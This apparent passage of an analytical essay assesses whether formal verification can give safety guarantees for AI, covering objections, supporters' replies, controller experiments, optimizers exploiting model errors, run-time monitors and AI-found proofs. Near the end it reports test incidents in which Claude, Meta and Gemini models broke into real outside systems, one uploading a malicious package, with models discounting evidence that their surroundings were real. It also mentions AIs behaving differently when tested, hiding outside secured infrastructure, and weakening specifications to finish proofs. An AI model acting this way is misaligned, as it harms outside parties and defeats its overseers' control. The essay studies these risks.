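Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. In 2021, a verification tool helped rule out internal software faults in the system that landed NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars. It could not rule out a defective transistor or anything else that might go wrong in the physical landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes roughly a fifth of the failure risk to software. Removing that fifth would still leave about 40% of missions failing.

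The AI threats that cause the most concern are harder to model than a landing, because they involve human bodies and minds. Dickson argues that predicting exactly what a new virus would do would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation also needs data about its starting state. By 2024, scientists at Google had mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says proofs about biology would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

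Dickson also asks how a user could know that a proof applies to the machine they are using. Someone would have to inspect its circuits for defects and hidden changes. A person using a chatbot over the internet cannot do this, so even a flawless proof might apply to a different system from the one that answers.

A further objection, from the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, applies to software alone. Suppose a designer wants to prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database through a series of innocent-looking requests. The designer can prove that the program does what it should, but proving that it harms nothing else would require a description of everything else it might harm, including undiscovered bugs.

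The objection that harm is difficult to specify may be the hardest to answer, because it remains even if physics and biology present no problem. A specification such as "the car keeps 0.3 metres from the walls" concerns a few quantities that engineers can list in advance, but no such list exists for "the AI causes no serious harm".

Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the limits are fundamental. One result is that even simplified forms of what Young calls semantic self-verification are NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. This worst-case result does not show that the systems engineers want to build are hard to verify, especially if they design those systems to be easy to verify. For example, verifying neural networks is at least as hard as solving the logic puzzles in the SAT ReLU benchmark,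 which belong to the same class, yet one tool solved all 100 of them.

### How supporters reply

Omohundro, replying in the same comments, accepts most of Dickson's specific points but argues that engineers do not have to verify whatever system they are given, because they can design systems so that a proof is possible. The racing-car experiment offers some support for this. Covering the reflective surfaces in the hallway made the sensor model more accurate and cut crashes by three quarters, without any change to the networks.

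Supporters also say that Dickson attacks a broader goal than the actual proposals. A comment published with the essay points out that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. Such a machine could check each order against a list without simulating a human body. Other examples are computers that nobody can log in to without valid credentials, and AI chips that work only in permitted places.

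These narrower goals are much more realistic, but they guarantee less. A synthesizer that rejects every sequence on a list may still make a dangerous unlisted one, and a buyer might order harmless-looking pieces from several suppliers. Each time designers narrow a specification to make it provable, more of the original danger falls outside it. Omohundro acknowledges a similar limit in his own approach, which is to secure the infrastructure that an AI might attack. He calls the possibility of an AI hiding outside that infrastructure a potentially huge problem.

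Another reply is to use conservative models. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes theoretical work on models that deliberately overestimate what a system and its surroundings might do. These have the same drawback as requiring a car to allow for every possible disturbance. If a chatbot's verifier used a world model in which readers could do anything with an answer, it would have to reject nearly every answer, because some possible reader could cause harm with almost any useful one. Limiting what readers are assumed to do would make the chatbot useful again, but the guarantee would then depend on that assumption being true.

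Run-time monitors can help with false assumptions only if the evidence arrives in time to act on it. For the quadrotor near the fan, it did. The effects of an AI's advice may not appear for months, and by then no backup controller can withdraw the advice. Monitors are better suited to an AI that runs a power grid or a computer network, where measurements arrive continuously and operators can disconnect the AI using tested methods.

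The supporters' strongest reply is to compare guaranteed safe AI with testing alone, the main way companies assess advanced AI. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Testing also rests on assumptions about the world, which are often harder to see. If a self-driving car completes a million miles without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about three per million miles. That limit holds only if conditions stay the same, and they may not if other drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars. An AI might also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently.

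Controller experiments give this comparison mixed support. In the quadrotor simulation that satisfied the assumptions of its proof, the filters prevented every violation. On the real racing car, verified networks were hardly safer than unverified ones, even with most of the reflections removed. So a proof can make a large difference when its model is right, but it does not reliably make a system safer when important parts of the model are wrong. Developers can use both methods, and Dalrymple and colleagues recommend combining them.

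They also argue that any AI able to threaten humanity must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This does not quite follow, because an attacker can correct mistakes along the way and needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof needs a model that covers every plan that might cause harm.

### Do the results from controllers carry over?

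Violation rates from these experiments, such as the crash rate of 23 in 70, can't be used to estimate how often a guarantee for an advanced AI would fail, because researchers often chose the systems to expose a particular weakness. The causes of the violations are more informative, though they apply to some uses of AI much more than to others.

| Cause in controllers | Software inside a computer | AI that acts among people |
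|---|---|---|
| Time steps | Mostly absent, since programs run in steps | Effects may appear long after the action |
| Dynamics | The rules of a program can be exact | No complete model exists |
| Error bounds | Often unnecessary | Estimates depend on past data |
| Sensors | Data may be false when they enter | The AI may misjudge people and situations |
| Feasibility and timing | Refusing a request is often safe | Refusing or waiting may do harm |
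| Arithmetic | Integers avoid the problem | Small compared with model error |
| Code | Bugs remain possible | Bugs remain possible |

The argument for extending this evidence to physical and social settings is that larger systems are harder to model. The quadrotor model in the fan experiment had two state variables and used physics that engineers have understood for centuries, yet a household fan was enough to break its assumptions. If specialists in a laboratory can overlook sideways wind or shiny walls, it is reasonable to expect larger omissions in a model of an economy.

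Many of the violations were small, though, and researchers could usually explain and fix them. One robot's tool came less than a millimetre too close to a switch, and a quadrotor stopped leaving its safe set after researchers changed the set's shape. Engineers improve other technologies in the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues cite figures showing that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with less than 0.4% per decade after engineers understood bridges better.

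This argument works well for systems whose failures people can survive. The racing-car researchers could cover the walls and drive again, but nobody could try again after a catastrophe caused by AI. Guarantees for the most dangerous systems would have to be right the first time, and the experiments include few new physical systems whose first proof covered everything that mattered. The published cases probably also make violations look easier to explain than they are, because researchers are more likely to write up failures they understand.

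Purely digital systems are a more hopeful case. Ammann describes a project by the US defence research agency DARPA in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter. These proofs had an advantage over controller proofs because people define what a program means rather than measure it. But the software still runs on physical hardware, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting that hardware. In one such attack, RowHammer, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits change in neighbouring rows, which cannot happen in the usual model of a computer.

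### An optimizer may find the errors

RowHammer also illustrates a difference between most controller experiments and the problem of controlling advanced AI. Disturbances such as the fan's wind on the quadrotor and laser reflections off walls did not target the system's weak points. A capable optimizer, meaning a system that searches many possible plans for the best one, can favor plans that exploit errors in a model even if nobody intends it. A plan may look best because the model overestimates how well it will work.

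Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of research on learned world models, describe this effect and warn against inferring safety from a model's predictive accuracy alone. A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model is wrong about one action in a million, and each error makes a dangerous action look both safe and unusually effective. A system that chooses at random takes such an action about once in a million steps. Another system compares 10,000 random candidates at each step and takes the one that looks best. The chance that at least one of them is such an error is

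1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%,

and the system will choose it whenever it appears. Its rate of dangerous errors is about 10,000 times higher, although the model is the same.

The example assumes the worst case, in which every error makes an action look attractive. It still shows that the ε in the footnote's formula depends on both the model and the policy, so a value measured while an AI behaves normally may be far too low once the AI becomes better at searching.

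Small-scale evidence of this already exists. Jia and Rinard searched for images that contradicted a verifier's verdict and found some. Testing random images would probably not have revealed these errors.

Worst-case proofs provide some protection because, as long as the real system stays within the model, they hold even for a highly capable policy that tries to cause a violation. Guarantees that rest on probabilities learned from data are more vulnerable to such a policy, because it can change how often rare situations occur. Designers could restrict an AI to actions for which they have tested the model thoroughly, but this would also exclude many of the new ideas people want from advanced AI.

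### Proofs have become cheaper

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro reported that the best AI system could prove 82.6% of the theorems in a standard collection, and they correctly expected rapid progress. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

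This is strong evidence for one part of the guaranteed safe AI proposal. Nobody has to read 17 million lines or trust Claude to accept the result, because a much smaller program checks the proof. People must still check that the theorem in the file is the Riemann hypothesis, which is manageable because the statement is short and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning since the 19th century.

For a safety proof, the corresponding text is the specification and the whole world model. It may be very long, and people may disagree about what it should contain. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions. Part of ARIA's programme develops ways for people to examine them. A new risk arises if the same AI writes both the specification and the proof, because weakening the specification may be the easiest way to complete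 a difficult proof.

Making proofs easier to compute could still improve models indirectly. Engineers often simplify a model because the verifier cannot handle a better one. Waite and colleagues, for example, could not use their most accurate model of LiDAR faults for this reason, though a more powerful verifier might have handled it. But the original researchers could not have learned from such a verifier that the walls were reflective, because neither the model nor the specification included that fact.

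Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would help with proofs, but that major help with modelling the world would come only with superintelligence, if at all. The mathematical results of 2026 confirm the prediction about proofs. They do not test the prediction about modelling, because the axioms of mathematics do not have to match a physical system.

### The simulation that was connected to the internet

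Incidents in 2026 show how an assumption can fail in a digital system. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

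Nobody had proved anything about these tests, so no theorem failed. The tests are still relevant because a proof could easily have relied on the same mistaken assumption, that the test network had no route to the internet. A verifier could have correctly proved from that assumption that nothing the model did could affect outside systems, and the break-ins would still have happened.

The incidents also count against relying on the AI to notice such a mistake. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged this behaviour misaligned but found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. The models could leave the conditions that the testers had assumed just by working hard on the task while a route out was open, without any plan to escape.

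Similar failures have happened elsewhere. CNN reported that a Meta model entered a real company's systems during testing (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026), and The Indian Express reported that a Google model entered real companies' systems during tests (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026).

Supporters of formal guarantees can also cite the Anthropic incidents in favour of their approach. A program can determine whether a network has a route to the internet by checking every connection its configuration permits. This is far easier than predicting how a virus will affect a human body. In late 2025, Dalrymple named a formally verified firewall as his leading candidate for a first demonstration of ARIA's tools. A monitor would also work well here, because any message to an outside address shows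 at once that the assumption is false, and cutting the connection during a test does little harm.

The check would have to cover the actual network. If an engineer verifies a configuration file and a colleague later adds a connection, the proof no longer describes the network. The verified system would therefore have to control every later change or repeat the check before each test.
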